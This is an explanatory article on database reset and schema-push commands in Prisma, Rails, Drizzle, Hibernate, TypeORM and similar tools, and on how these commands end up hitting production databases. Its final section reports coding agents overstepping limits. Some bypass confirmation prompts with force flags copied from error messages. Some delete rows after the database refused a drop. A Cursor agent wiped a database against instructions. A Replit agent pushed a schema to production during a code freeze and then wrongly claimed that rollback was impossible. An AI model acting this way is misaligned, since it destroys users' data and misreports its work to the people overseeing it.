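Entity Framework, Microsoft's database library for .NET applications, had a setting named `DropCreateDatabaseIfModelChanges` in versions before Entity Framework Core. When the library creates a database, it stores a description of the code's data model in it. When the application next starts and first uses the database, the library compares this description with the current code. If they differ, it deletes the database, creates a new one from the code and runs a seeding method if the developer wrote one.

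The comparison does not include the live tables, so a `notes` column added by hand would not trigger a deletion, but adding a birthday field to the code would. Automatic deletion is convenient in a project's first weeks, when the model changes several times a day and the database contains nothing of value. If the setting were still on when the shop deployed the birthday field, the application would try to delete the production database at startup. Whether it succeeded would depend on the permissions of the application's database account and on whether other programs were connected. Entity Framework Core has no such setting, so developers who want this behavior have to write their own calls to the methods that delete and create a database.

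Hibernate, a widely used Java database library, has a schema option that developers can set to `create-drop`. With this setting, Hibernate drops and recreates the tables for the application's data classes every time the application starts, without checking for changes, and drops them again when it shuts down. Hibernate leaves tables that don't correspond to any class in the code in place. The `create` setting does the same at startup but doesn't drop the tables at shutdown.

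Hibernate's `create-drop` setting suits automated tests, which need empty tables each time. Spring Boot, a framework that many Java applications use with Hibernate, chooses it by default only for databases that run inside the application, and only if the project has no migration tool such as Flyway. But once a developer writes the setting into a configuration file, it applies to whichever database the file names. If that is the production database, starting the application would be enough to delete the customer records.

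Flyway came closest to resetting a database automatically because of drift. When a migration file's name or checksum no longer matched the history table, Flyway normally stopped with an error. If the `cleanOnValidationError` option was on, which it wasn't by default, Flyway instead ran its `clean` command, which drops everything in the namespaces it manages, and then applied all the migrations again. The `notes` column would not have triggered this, but the edit to the shop's phone migration would have emptied the database, even if the developer had only corrected a comment.

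Flyway's makers intended the option for development and have since removed it. The `clean` command still exists, but it has been disabled by default since version 9.

The table compares the commands and settings. "Tables" means empty tables unless it says otherwise.

| Command or setting | What it destroys | What comes back | Asks first? | What skips the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma up to 6.4.1, `migrate dev` after drift | Database or namespace | Tables from migrations, plus seed data if the project has a script | Yes | Nothing; someone must type "y" |
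| Prisma 7 `migrate reset` | Database or namespace | Tables from migrations | Yes | `--force` |
| Rails `db:reset` | Database | Tables from the snapshot, plus seed data | No | Not needed |
| Rails `db:migrate:reset` | Database | Tables from migrations | No | Not needed |
| Rails `db:schema:load` | Tables listed in `schema.rb` | The same tables | No | Not needed |
| Django `flush` | Rows in the application's tables | Only rows that Django generates itself, such as its list of permissions | Yes | `--noinput` |
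| django-extensions `reset_db` | Database | An empty database without tables | Yes | `--noinput` |
| Laravel `migrate:fresh` | All tables | Tables from migrations, plus seed data with `--seed` | Only if the settings say production | `--force` |
| Supabase `db reset` | Local database | Tables from migrations, plus seed data | No | Not needed |
| Supabase `db reset --linked` | Everything users created in the hosted database | Tables from migrations, plus seed data | Yes | `--yes` |
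| Entity Framework `DropCreateDatabaseIfModelChanges` | Database | Tables from the code, plus seed data if the project has any | No | Not needed |
| Hibernate `create-drop` | Tables for the application's data classes | The same tables, at the next start | No | Not needed |
| Flyway `cleanOnValidationError` (removed) | Everything in the namespaces Flyway manages | Tables from migrations | No | Not needed |

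## Commands that force the live schema to match the code

A schema push usually does less damage than a reset because it changes only the parts of the database that differ from the code. If the shop's developer adds an optional `city` field to the code and pushes, the `customers` table gets a new column and the existing rows keep their values. But a push can destroy data when the database contains something the code doesn't.

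Drizzle divides its `drizzle-kit push` command into four steps:

1. Read the table definitions in the code and make a snapshot of the schema they describe.
2. Introspect the database to get its current schema.
3. Compare the two and generate SQL statements that would remove the differences.
4. Run those statements on the database.

Prisma's `db push` works in much the same way. According to Prisma's *Prototyping your schema*, the command uses the same engine as Prisma's migrations but doesn't update the `_prisma_migrations` table.

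The comparison treats the code as correct, so anything that exists only in the database counts as a mistake to remove. That can include things the developer had no way to write in the code. In *Prisma Migrate Drops Custom Migrations*, a thread on Prisma's GitHub page about a destructive migration that Prisma had generated, one reply said the database probably used a generated column, whose values the database calculates itself. Prisma's schema language did not support generated columns, so Prisma would "of course try to clean up your database".

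### A renamed column

Suppose the developer renames the `name` field to `full_name` in the code and pushes. The tool finds a `name` column that is only in the database and a `full_name` column that is only in the code. Two sets of statements could remove this difference:

```sql
-- Drop one column and add another
ALTER TABLE "customers" DROP COLUMN "name";
ALTER TABLE "customers" ADD COLUMN "full_name" VARCHAR(100) NOT NULL;

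-- Rename the column
ALTER TABLE "customers" RENAME COLUMN "name" TO "full_name";
```

On an empty table, renaming a column produces the same columns as dropping it and adding one with the new name. But if the production table holds 10,000 names in that column, the rename keeps them and the drop deletes them. Neither schema shows which change the developer intended.

The database host PlanetScale has the same problem because it also works out changes by comparing two finished schemas. A tool could guess that a column was renamed if the old and new columns look alike, but PlanetScale's *Handling table and column renames* describes a case where guessing fails. If a developer renames one column and drops the one next to it, the tool can't reliably determine which of the two old columns became the new one. PlanetScale therefore alerts the user to simple changes that look like renames, but never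 generates the rename itself.

Prisma always treats a renamed field as one column dropped and another added. Prisma's *Customizing migrations* warns about this and advises developers to replace the contents of the migration file with a `RENAME COLUMN` statement before it runs. `db push` creates no file to edit, so a developer who wants to keep the column's data has to rename the column by hand first, which leaves the push with nothing to change.

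Drizzle prompts the developer about possible renames, which it describes as a case its tool can't resolve automatically. If the developer picks the rename, the 10,000 names survive. But Drizzle only prompts when a single comparison finds both a new item and a missing one, as the source code in Supermodel Tools' *promptNamedWithSchemasConflict()* shows for tables. If the developer deletes `name` from the code and pushes, then adds `full_name` and pushes again, Drizzle doesn't prompt.

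The `--force` option of `drizzle-kit push` skips Drizzle's data-loss warning but not its question about renames, so the command can crash when there is no terminal for someone to answer in. *ci(migrations): fail dev schema push with an actionable error on rename/drop prompt*, by TheodoreSpeaks, describes such a crash in June 2026, when an automated script ran `drizzle-kit push --force` on a project's shared development database. The code had one new table and no longer included two old ones, and Drizzle crashed when it tried to ask whether the new table was a renamed one.

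The crash protected the data. TheodoreSpeaks left the failure in place and added a message with instructions to drop the old tables by hand. The project's staging and production databases were unaffected because they used a migration file that listed exactly which tables to create and drop.

### Prisma's `--accept-data-loss` and `--force-reset`

Prisma's `db push` has two options for getting past a problem, and they destroy very different amounts of data.

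If the push would drop the shop's `notes` column, Prisma displays a warning that the change might lose data. It then displays the prompt "Do you want to ignore the warning(s)?", as shown in Mintlify's *Schema prototyping*. In a non-interactive run, it stops with an error instead. Madden points out that the error text includes the option that bypasses it, `--accept-data-loss`. With that option, Prisma drops the column but keeps the customers' other details.

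The rename runs into a different error. `full_name` is a required column because every customer must have a name, but the code gives no default value for the 10,000 existing rows. Prisma can't add such a column to a table with rows, so it reports a change that "cannot be executed". The option to accept data loss doesn't help because it only ignores warnings. The error message suggests `--force-reset`, which empties the database before building the tables from the code. Prisma can then add the column because no existing rows need a value.

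The developer only wanted to rename a column, but the reset deleted every customer record and the rows in every other table it removed. If `full_name` had been optional, the developer could have run the push with `--accept-data-loss`, which would have deleted only the names.

Prisma's guide to prototyping shows the same error. It has the reader create a user called Eloise with one blog post, then add a required `description` field to posts. When the push fails, the next step in the guide is `prisma migrate reset`. Resetting does almost no harm when Eloise is the only user, but the guide does not show how to add the field while keeping the rows.

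In *database migration*, a support thread for the web framework Wasp, a user was trying to add a required `vendorId` column to a table of products. The suggested fix was to add the column as optional, fill in a value for each existing product, and then make it required. A developer could do the same by pushing the schema twice and running a short script in between.

Another weakness of `--accept-data-loss` is that it permits losses before anyone knows what they are. Madden compares options like this to blank cheques. Suppose the shop's developer adds the flag to a script to drop one unused column, and leaves it there. If someone later runs the script from the February branch, the flag lets the tool delete every customer's birthday. Mintlify nevertheless lists automated pipelines among the places to use the flag.

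According to Prisma, developers cannot preview what `db push` will do, but they can first use `migrate diff` to compare the live schema with the one in the code. Prisma 8 replaces `db push` with `db update`, which lists the destructive operations before asking for approval.

### Drizzle's warnings and when it empties a table

Drizzle checks whether a table has any rows before warning about data loss. Supermodel Tools' *pgSuggestions()*, a copy of part of Drizzle's code for PostgreSQL, shows that it drops an empty table without a warning. For a column, it counts the rows in the whole table and not the values in that column. If the shop used Drizzle, the warning about `notes` would read:

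```text
· You're about to delete notes column in customers table with 10000 items
```

Only 400 customers have notes, but the number Drizzle reports would be the same if none did. Drizzle then prints a warning in capitals that the loss is permanent and lists "No, abort" as the first choice, as Supermodel Tools' *pgPush()* shows.

Some of these warnings cover much more than the change the developer made. In the MySQL code copied in Supermodel Tools' *logSuggestionsAndReturn()*, changing a column's type in a table with rows adds a `truncate table` statement, which deletes every row. Supermodel Tools' *libSqlLogSuggestionsAndReturn()* shows that in the code for libSQL, a variant of SQLite, a new required column without a default value adds a statement that does the same. Emptying the table prevents existing rows from blocking the change.

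Under the MySQL rule, lengthening the shop's `phone` column from 20 characters to 30 counts as a change of type, so Drizzle would propose deleting all 10,000 customers first, even though every existing phone number would fit. On libSQL, answering the rename question wrongly would delete the customers as well as their names, because `full_name` is a required column.

In November 2023, focused_morning (2023) asked why the only options were to truncate a table or cancel, even though one of the changes shortened a column from 191 characters to 36 and all 48 values in it were exactly 36 characters long. ORESoftware, in *drizzle ORM command results in truncating table*, reported losing every row in the `skills` table after Drizzle changed a column's type.

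Drizzle can also propose truncating a table when nothing needs to change. In *push not detecting existing constraint and then failing with error*, Abraham describes a PostgreSQL table with 29 rows and a unique constraint, which prevents two rows from having the same values in certain columns. Drizzle did not detect the constraint and offered to truncate the table before adding it. Abraham queried the database and found the constraint there under the right name. Nobody in the thread found the cause, and one reply suggested resetting the development database before pushing.

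In *push keeps wanting to truncate my existing table data*, another user, arush, had added a code comment to remind people to disable certain table definitions before a push, "else it will DELETE ALL DATA IN THESE TABLES".

The `--force` option accepts all data-loss statements in advance, including the ones that empty a table. If the shop used MySQL and this version of Drizzle, `drizzle-kit push --force` would delete all the customer records to lengthen the phone number column, without asking for confirmation. Drizzle introduced the option in version 0.23.0 and made it available only on the command line, so users can't leave it on in the project's settings file, though they can still put it in a script.

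Drizzle can also preview changes with `drizzle-kit push --explain`, which prints the SQL statements without running them. The developer would see whether Drizzle planned to rename `name` or drop it.

### Tables that belong to other programs

Many databases serve more than one program. Suppose the shop uses a newsletter program that keeps 3,000 subscribers in the same database, in its own table called `newsletter_signups`. The shop's code doesn't use this table, so the table isn't defined there. When the developer pushes the new `city` field, the tool also finds that `newsletter_signups` is in the database but not in the code, and it adds a statement to drop the table.

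The developer may not recognize the table, especially if the database host created it. In *Issue with Drizzle ORM and drizzle-kit push with Tembo Cloud PostgreSQL*, a developer wanted to add one constraint to a table of users. Drizzle would also have dropped `pg_stat_statements` and `pg_stat_statements_info`, which belong to a PostgreSQL extension for query statistics that the host had installed by default. The developer tried to exclude them with Drizzle's filter settings but couldn't get the filters to work.

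wilsonowilson, in *[BUG]: Drizzle-kit*, had a similar experience with a test version of Drizzle 1.0, which proposed deleting the `pscale_extensions` namespace and its two tables. PlanetScale had apparently set up the namespace for its own use. Restricting Drizzle to the `public` namespace solved the problem.

By default, Drizzle manages every table in every namespace. Developers can limit it to certain tables with `tablesFilter` or certain namespaces with `schemaFilter`, and they can use `extensionsFilters` to list extensions whose tables it should ignore. If the shop set `tablesFilter` to `["customers"]`, a push would leave the newsletter table alone.

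In July 2025, Prisma added its own way to exempt tables from schema changes (Prisma, 2025). Developers list "externally managed" tables in the project's settings, and Prisma can still read and write their rows. `migrate dev` and `db push` issue no statements that change these tables' structure, according to Prisma's *feat(multi-schema): ORM-1113 external tables push and diff*. Prisma's *External tables* gives tables run by login services such as Clerk and Auth0 as an example, and still labels the feature a preview.

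Prisma's setting lists the tables to ignore, whereas Drizzle's `tablesFilter` can list the tables to manage. If the newsletter program adds a second table, a Drizzle filter that names only `customers` will protect that table, but in Prisma someone has to add it to the list before the next push.

### TypeORM and Sequelize

Some libraries can push the schema whenever the application starts. TypeORM, a database library for TypeScript and JavaScript, does this if a developer sets `synchronize` to `true`. The online shop framework Vendure, which uses TypeORM, compares the setting to generating and running a migration every time the server starts.

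According to *TypeORM Migrations in Production*, if a field is missing from the code, TypeORM drops its column the next time the application starts, without a confirmation prompt. This makes it risky to roll back an application. If the shop released a faulty update and restored the version from before the `add_birthday` migration, starting the old code would delete every birthday.

TypeORM's *Data Source Options* warns against using `synchronize` in production because "you can lose production data". TypeORM recommends a migration for renames, such as renaming the `title` column in a table with thousands of posts.

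Sequelize, another JavaScript library, has a `sync()` function that creates any missing tables. With `alter: true`, it also changes existing tables to match the code. With `force: true`, it drops and recreates the tables, so `sequelize.sync({ force: true })` would empty the shop's `customers` table even if its columns already matched the code. Sequelize's *Model Basics* calls both options potentially destructive and advises against them in production.

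### When a push makes sense

Push is fast, and it suits a developer who hasn't settled on a design. Prisma's guide describes someone who stores a post's tags as a list of text, moves them to a separate table, then goes back to the list. Migrations would leave three files that mostly cancel each other out, while push leaves none and lets the developer write one migration for the final design.

In Prisma 7, creating that migration requires resetting the database first, because `migrate dev` treats the pushed changes as drift. The guide presents the reset as a normal step, which is reasonable for a local development database.

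Push also has documented uses beyond local experiments. Prisma recommends `db push` over its migration commands for databases on PlanetScale. A developer can push changes to a development branch of the database and then open a deploy request, which asks PlanetScale to apply them to another branch. PlanetScale works out the changes itself, so it doesn't need migration files. Prisma also offers push instead of migrations for MongoDB, which doesn't require a fixed structure. According to Mintlify, push only manages indexes there.

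Drizzle recommends push for hosted databases such as PlanetScale, Neon and Turso, and says that "dozens of teams and solo developers" use it as their main way of changing production databases. This is Drizzle's own account, and it doesn't say how those teams handle renames or how often they lose data. But it is plausible, because many schema changes only add tables or columns, and a push can make those without touching existing rows.

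The case for push is much weaker when a change has to move data. PlanetScale's host-managed process doesn't solve this problem either. To rename a column there, a developer has to add the new column, update the application to write to both columns, copy the old values across, switch the application to the new column, and only then drop the old one. This takes at least two deploy requests.

Suppose the shop wants to split `name` into `first_name` and `last_name`. On the laptop, the developer could push the two new columns, run a script that fills them in, and push again to remove `name`. Push keeps no record of these steps, so someone would have to remember to run the script between the two pushes on production. If they pushed only the finished code, with data loss accepted and the new columns optional, production would have the right columns but lose the names of its 10,000 customers. Pushing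 the old code again would not undo this. The old `name` column is required and has no default value, so Prisma would refuse to add it to a table with rows and would suggest `--force-reset`.

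## Why the commands assume a disposable local database

Resets and pushes are sensible when a database is disposable, meaning that a developer can lose all its contents and easily recreate them. Prisma's *Mental model*, a guide to version 6, lists this assumption as a requirement: "The databases you use in development environments are disposable". According to the guide, `migrate dev` is only for such databases.

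### The case for throwing a database away

The reasoning goes back at least to 2003, when *Evolutionary Database Design*, by Fowler and Sadalage, described Atlas, a project at the software consultancy ThoughtWorks. Atlas had about thirty developers and more than 200 tables, and its database design changed throughout development. Each developer had a private copy of the database, so they could try out a design and abandon it without breaking anyone else's work. On a typical day there were about a hundred copies on people's workstations, and Sadalage was the only full-time administrator, although many database specialists had thought that giving each developer a copy would be unmanageable.

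The copies were easy to replace. The team made every schema change with a script and kept all the scripts, so running them in order would bring an old copy up to date. Each copy also came with sample rows, such as a list of US states and a few customers. Similarly, the shop's laptop database has its structure in three migration files and its 20 customers in a seed script, so resetting it loses nothing.

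Rebuilding a database from empty also tests the migration files. Suppose a developer adds the `notes` column by hand and the shop's code reads it, but no migration creates it. The code works on that developer's laptop and fails on a new colleague's. Resetting the developer's database removes the column, so the code fails there too and the developer sees the mistake right away.

But this test can't catch a migration that fails only when there are existing rows, because a reset replays the migrations on empty tables and loads the seed data afterwards. Fowler and Sadalage kept sample rows in their databases partly to catch such failures, and they updated everyone's existing copies with each new script instead of rebuilding them. Their article is better support for private, replaceable databases than for frequent resets.

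A reset also avoids guesswork. Say a developer on an unfinished branch tries out a migration that splits `name` into `first_name` and `last_name`, then switches to a branch where a colleague has made `name` longer. To keep the rows, the tool would have to rejoin the names without instructions, because Prisma 7's migration files contain only forward steps. A wrong guess could leave the laptop with a database unlike anyone else's. When the rows are 20 invented customers, dropping them is quicker and guarantees that the schema matches the files.

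Prisma 8 handles branches better, but developers still have to do some of this work themselves. In an example from Prisma's documentation, Alice adds a `phone` field on one branch and Bob adds an `avatar` field on another. Bob's branch merges first, so Alice has to plan a new migration that starts from production's current schema. Prisma works out the schema change, but Alice has to copy over any steps she wrote by hand in her original migration, such as moving data between columns. For her own development database, the documentation suggests skipping migrations and running `db update`.

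### Four conditions

The case for these commands is a good one as long as four conditions hold:

1. The target database is local, or at least private to one developer.
2. The developer can recreate its rows.
3. The person running the command knows which database it will act on.
4. A person reads the warning before the tool deletes anything.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A private database may contain rows that exist nowhere else. A shared test database may contain only seed data, but resetting it still interrupts everyone using it. If the database isn't disposable, the only protection left is an operator who knows which database the command targets and reads the warning.

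The tools mostly document these conditions rather than enforce them. Prisma writes that `migrate dev` and `migrate reset` are for development only and "should not affect production data", but they will affect that data if they connect to a production database. `migrate dev` won't run non-interactively, since nobody would be there to answer its prompts. The same page explains how to get past this in Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, by starting the container in interactive mode.

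Madden says database tools reflect a decades-old attitude that users should be sure they know what they're doing and that if they lose data, it's their own fault.

### How a command finds its database

The command `npx prisma migrate reset` doesn't include an address. Prisma 7 gets one from a configuration file in the project, `prisma.config.ts`, which for the shop looks like this:

```ts
import "dotenv/config"; // reads the .env file
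import { defineConfig, env } from "prisma/config";

export default defineConfig({
  datasource: { url: env("DATABASE_URL") },
});
```

This file points Prisma to the environment variable `DATABASE_URL` for the address. An environment variable is a named value that a program receives from the terminal or server that starts it. Developers often keep these values in a text file named `.env` in the project folder, and the first line of the configuration loads that file with the dotenv library. This lets the same code run on every machine and keeps passwords out of version control.

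The terminal and the `.env` file can set `DATABASE_URL` to different values. According to dotenvx's *Environment Variable Precedence*, dotenv traditionally gives a variable that is already set precedence over the file. This is useful on servers, where an operator may need to override a setting without editing a file.

On a laptop, the same rule can send a command to the wrong database. Suppose the shop's `.env` file contains the laptop database's address. In the morning, the developer opens a terminal and sets `DATABASE_URL` to the production address to look up a customer's order. In the afternoon there are two terminal windows open, both in the same project folder:

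```text
# Window 1: DATABASE_URL is not set, so dotenv takes it from .env
npx prisma migrate reset --force
# acts on postgresql://shop:...@localhost:5432/shop

# Window 2: DATABASE_URL is still set from the morning
npx prisma migrate reset --force
# acts on postgresql://shop:...@db.shop.example:5432/shop
```

The first command deletes 20 fake customers and the second deletes 10,000 real ones, even though the command, code, migration files and `.env` file are the same both times. A developer who checked the target in `.env` before running the second command would see `localhost`.

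The developer could find the real target by printing the variable in that window, or by reading the address if the tool shows it in a prompt. Prisma's old reset prompt included the host and port. But even an address can mislead, because some developers reach a production database through a tunnel, which forwards a port on the laptop to the remote server. The live database then has an address such as `localhost:5433`.

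Prisma 7 no longer loads `.env` files itself. Earlier versions looked for them in the project's main folder, next to the schema file, and in the `prisma` folder. Prisma's *Environment variables* says these versions stopped with an error if two of the files set different values for `DATABASE_URL`. The page doesn't mention a similar check for a conflict between a file and a value set in the terminal.

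The page also warns that keeping the database addresses for several environments in one `.env` file risks deleting the production database. Developers who do this often switch databases by putting a `#` in front of the line they don't want, and they can easily forget to switch back. Prisma suggests keeping a separate file for each environment and naming the file when running a command.

Prisma (2025) announced the change in November with version 7.0.0 and wrote that it "removes any accidental loading of environment variables". The practical change is smaller than that suggests, because the sample configuration in Prisma's *Upgrade to v7* begins with the same dotenv import as the shop's, which loads `.env` again. Bun, which some developers use to run JavaScript, loads the file without any import. Developers can now see and change the loading step, but by default dotenv still uses a value left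 over in the terminal instead of the one in `.env`.

In December 2025, Prisma 7.2.0 added an option to give the database address on the command line (Prisma, 2025). It works with `migrate dev`, `db push` and `db pull`, so a developer can make the target visible in the command. The release notes don't list `migrate reset` among the commands that accept it.

**In Rails, `DATABASE_URL` overrides the project's configuration file.** Rails projects list their databases in `database.yml` under headings such as `development` and `production`, and the `RAILS_ENV` variable selects one. But if `DATABASE_URL` is set, Rails takes the host, database name, user and password from it, unless the selected heading has its own `url` line. A developer whose `DATABASE_URL` points to production can therefore run `db:reset` with `RAILS_ENV` set to `development` and still connect to production.

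Heroku gives a practical reason for making `DATABASE_URL` take precedence over `database.yml`. Developers often commit a `database.yml` file that gives `localhost` as the database's address, which works on a laptop but fails on Heroku, where the database runs on a different machine. The change fixed those deployments, but it also meant that anyone who copied the production `DATABASE_URL` to a laptop would connect to the production database from there.

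### Production settings on a laptop

Many Heroku customers copied production settings to their laptops because those settings made it easier to investigate bugs that appeared only in production. People wrote small tools to fetch them. One, the npm package *heroku-env*, writes an application's entire Heroku configuration to a `.env` file or loads it into the terminal. According to its instructions, PostgreSQL's command-line tools will then connect to Heroku automatically. These tools include `pg_restore`, which can overwrite a database.

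In December 2015 the developer arielvalentin published a one-line script for creating development settings from production ones. It downloads the Heroku configuration and replaces the word "production" with "development", which changes the label without choosing a different database. The script also replaces every colon with an equals sign. That would garble a connection string, so it probably kept the developer from accidentally connecting to the production database, though this protection was unintended.

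Copied settings like these caused the data losses that, according to BigBinary, led Richard Schneeman to add a check to Rails 5. According to Heroku's *Container-Ready Rails 5*, dropping a production database "doesn't happen often" but is serious enough to justify extra protection. Neither source gives the number of incidents.

A single copied setting could break all four conditions. The target was then a live database of customer data, and Rails deleted its tables without a confirmation prompt. The developer might have set the variable hours earlier and forgotten it.

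Some developers also put the production database's connection settings under `development` in `database.yml`. In *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*, a thread on the Rails forum, a developer suggested that Rails compare the current connection with the one listed for production. Schneeman replied that this would miss cases where people had pasted the production settings into the development group to debug something, adding, "People do this." The Ruby Toolbox's *RailsDbGuard* describes a Ruby library written for the same mistake. Its introduction says it is "super easy to forget" that a laptop is still using the production database.

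Schneeman (2017), in *Config*, traced the problem to two kinds of setting that Rails encourages developers to change together: those that control behavior, such as whether the application may drop its database between tests, and the credentials that determine which database and other services it can reach. A mismatch between them is dangerous because dropping a database, which is normal in a test, is catastrophic in production. A developer who wants production behavior on a laptop, perhaps to measure the application's speed, can end up with production credentials as well.

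Experienced developers make these mix-ups too. When Schneeman began answering support requests about Ruby applications at Heroku, most of the seemingly impossible problems came from `RAILS_ENV` being set to `staging` when customers expected the application to behave as it did in production. When someone on the Rails mailing list assumed that these customers must be new, Schneeman answered that it happened to developers of all skill levels.

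### Development databases that aren't disposable

Private local databases also took a long time to become normal. OdeToCode (2008) advised developers to avoid shared databases "at all costs", while acknowledging that they gave the whole team schema changes immediately and kept everyone's test data in one place. *Developers and Desktop Databases* (2011) recalled that teams had shared one development database until developers' machines were powerful enough to run a system like Oracle alongside a code editor. Microsoft's *A look back to an early article on Evolutionary Database Design* noted that the vast majority of organizations had not adopted many of Fowler and Sadalage's practices.

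Resetting a shared database can delete a colleague's work, even if no customer has ever used the database. It may also delete test cases that took weeks to collect and that nobody thought to add to the seed script, such as an order with an unusual refund.

Today a development database may be on a laptop or with a hosting provider. The developer who accepted a reset while running `migrate dev --create-only` was connected to an Amazon address, and the one whose push would have dropped two PostgreSQL statistics tables was using the host Tembo. Drizzle recommends its push command for several hosted services. It is therefore not safe to assume that the target is local, though these cases don't show what share of developers use hosted databases for development.

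A hosted database can still be private and disposable, for example if the provider lets each developer create a copy and delete it later. But its address is a weaker clue to whether it is disposable. `localhost` suggests a developer's own machine, whereas the addresses of development and production databases at one provider may differ only in a string of random characters.

The rows in a development database can be valuable too. Although Fowler and Sadalage argued for replaceable copies, they recommended introducing real data from a project's first iteration, because it reveals problems that invented data doesn't. They also gave developers one script for backing up their own databases and another for copying a colleague's database to investigate a bug. A database that reproduces a rare bug isn't disposable until someone has fixed the bug, even if the database is private and contains no customer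 details.

A small project may have only one database. Suppose the shop's founder created a hosted database while building the site, named it `shop-dev`, and invited 50 people to try the site before launch. Their accounts and orders are real, but the database's name and the project's settings still label it as a development database. A check for the word "production" would not stop a reset, and the migration files and seed scripts could not restore the orders afterward because they don't contain them.

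People also can't be relied on to read a tool's warnings. The Rails commands don't show one, and a force flag in a script skips the prompt. People stop paying attention to a warning that appears every day. The developer whose `pg_cron` extension caused drift on every run had been typing "y" each time, which was harmless on that database but would have deleted all the data in production if the terminal had still been connected to it.

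## What changes when a coding agent runs the command

A coding agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, a program runs it in a shell, and the model reads the output before writing its next command. A developer can approve each command or let the agent work alone. All four conditions that make a reset safe are harder to meet in this loop.

### The four conditions in an agent's shell

The target database may not be local. An agent's shell normally inherits the environment variables of the terminal that started it, and the agent can usually read the project's `.env` file too. If the shop's developer starts an agent in a terminal where `DATABASE_URL` still points to production, the agent's Prisma commands will go there. The developer might remember setting the variable that morning, but the agent has no record of it.

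*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team in which three developers had turned off the approval step for their agents' commands because it interrupted their work. Their development environments also held credentials that could reach production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE` on production systems. Both were scratch tables that the developer had just created and meant to rebuild, so nobody lost anything, but nothing in the setup would have stopped the same command on a table that mattered. The case is anonymous, and the paper does not present it as evidence of how common such setups are.

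An agent also can't tell from the project's files whether the rows exist anywhere else. The shop's code and migrations describe the same `customers` table on the laptop and in production. Counting the rows wouldn't settle the question, because although 10,000 customers would strongly suggest production, a copy that a developer made for debugging would have just as many. The developer knows which database is the copy, but the agent can find out only if someone wrote it down or if it asks.

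Commands that don't name their target are another risk. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small AI models tasks on nine database systems, including the in-memory database Valkey. Valkey's `FLUSHDB` command empties whichever of its numbered databases the connection is using. Every new connection starts in database 0, so `FLUSHDB` empties that one unless the agent has selected another.

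In the experiment, database 0 held production data and database 1 held staging data, and the agents had a note explaining this. In 23 trials, agents with a task on staging ran `FLUSHDB` without first switching to database 1 and emptied production. The researchers acknowledge that their layout made this mistake possible, but `npx prisma migrate reset`, like `FLUSHDB`, doesn't name the database it acts on.

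Finally, Prisma's warning may go unread. If the shop's developer has approvals turned on, the agent's program shows the command before running it, but the command doesn't include the database's address, and Prisma prints its warning only after the command starts. With approvals off, the developer may not see the command or the warning until the task is over.

### From a refused command to an empty database

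Prisma's `migrate dev` refuses non-interactive runs. Prisma counts commands run from bash shells among these, and agents often work through such a shell.

Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to add a required `loyalty_points` field to the `customers` table. The shop is on a version of Prisma older than 6.15, which introduced a check for coding agents, and `DATABASE_URL` points to production. The agent edits the code's description of the table and then runs three commands:

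```text
npx prisma migrate dev
# Stops: the environment is non-interactive

npx prisma db push
# Stops: can't add a required column to a table with rows
# The error text suggests --force-reset

npx prisma db push --force-reset
# Empties the database, builds the tables from the code, and succeeds
```

The final table has the right columns but no customer rows. Giving the new field a default value of 0 would have fixed the second error without deleting any rows, but the option in the error message was `--force-reset`.

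The same thing happens in other cases. If the agent runs `migrate reset`, Prisma requires a confirmation that nobody can give. Madden quotes the error from such a run: "Use --force to run this command without user interaction." If a push would only drop the `notes` column, the error suggests `--accept-data-loss` instead.

These error messages tell a developer how to skip the prompt in a script that rebuilds a test database every night. That developer has already decided that the database is disposable and uses the force flag to express that decision. When an agent copies the flag from an error message, it skips the same prompt, although nobody has decided that the database is disposable.

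Madden's explanation is that "an agent's goal is a green exit code", the signal a program returns when it finishes without an error. A reset reliably produces one, because an empty table has no rows that conflict with a new column and a freshly built database has no drift. If the agent checks its work by running the command again, it will see no error.

Rails's `db:reset` and Laravel's `migrate:fresh` run without a prompt outside production, so an agent doesn't have to work around a refusal. Drizzle's prompt about renames is a better safeguard, though an unintended one, because it crashes a non-interactive run even with `--force`.

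Agents don't always stop when the database itself rejects a command, either. In one task set by Kaya and colleagues, agents had to free disk space using an account that could not drop or truncate tables. After the database rejected one of those commands, agents deleted rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The account could still delete rows because ordinary applications need that permission.

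### Three reported losses

Madden briefly describes a case in which a request about a single schema field ended with 87 dropped tables. The case comes from issue 36183 on the GitHub page of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The project's `.env` file pointed to production, and the agent dropped the tables after a schema warning. Madden doesn't name the command, so it could have been a reset, a push with a force flag or something else. The account is also second-hand, from a post promoting Prisma 8. If it is accurate, the agent didn't need to search for production credentials, because they were in the file that the project's tools read by default.

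**In one case, a coding agent reset a database to fix an error in the code.** *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB* (Per_Swede, 2025) is a first-hand report posted in July 2025 on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The user's application was failing to save boat preferences and returning a "conflict" error. The agent inspected the migration file for that table, concluded that the file referred to the wrong table of boat brands, and reset the database to apply a corrected version.

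The agent later said that the schema had been fine. The code was probably sending plain text to columns that required UUIDs, a standard format for identifiers, and the fix was to convert the values in the code. Per_Swede wrote that this was the second time the agent had wiped the database, despite instructions not to do such things. Per_Swede did not name the reset command in the post or say whether the database was local.

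When asked why it had reset the database, the agent wrote, "I treated the database like code". This describes the mistake well, since customer rows, unlike code, can't be restored from version control. But it isn't reliable evidence of what caused the reset, because the agent wrote it afterwards, in reply to an angry user, and contradicted itself about the facts. It first said that the migration file had incorrect references, then that the file was fine.

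In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language requests. The agent deleted the production database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze and a file of standing instructions prohibited changes without permission. heise's *Artificial intelligence* quotes a message from Lemkin's screenshots in which the agent named a schema push script, writing that it "ran npm run db:push without your permission because I panicked" when the database appeared empty.

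`npm run` runs whatever command a project has saved under the given name, and the quoted message doesn't include the command saved as `db:push`. Drizzle's push command is a plausible guess, because Replit now uses Drizzle's tool to update production databases when customers publish their apps.

According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent explained that it saw an empty database and assumed the push would be safe. But a push to an empty database has no rows to delete. Either the agent misread the state of the database or something had emptied it earlier, and the published messages don't show which.

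According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

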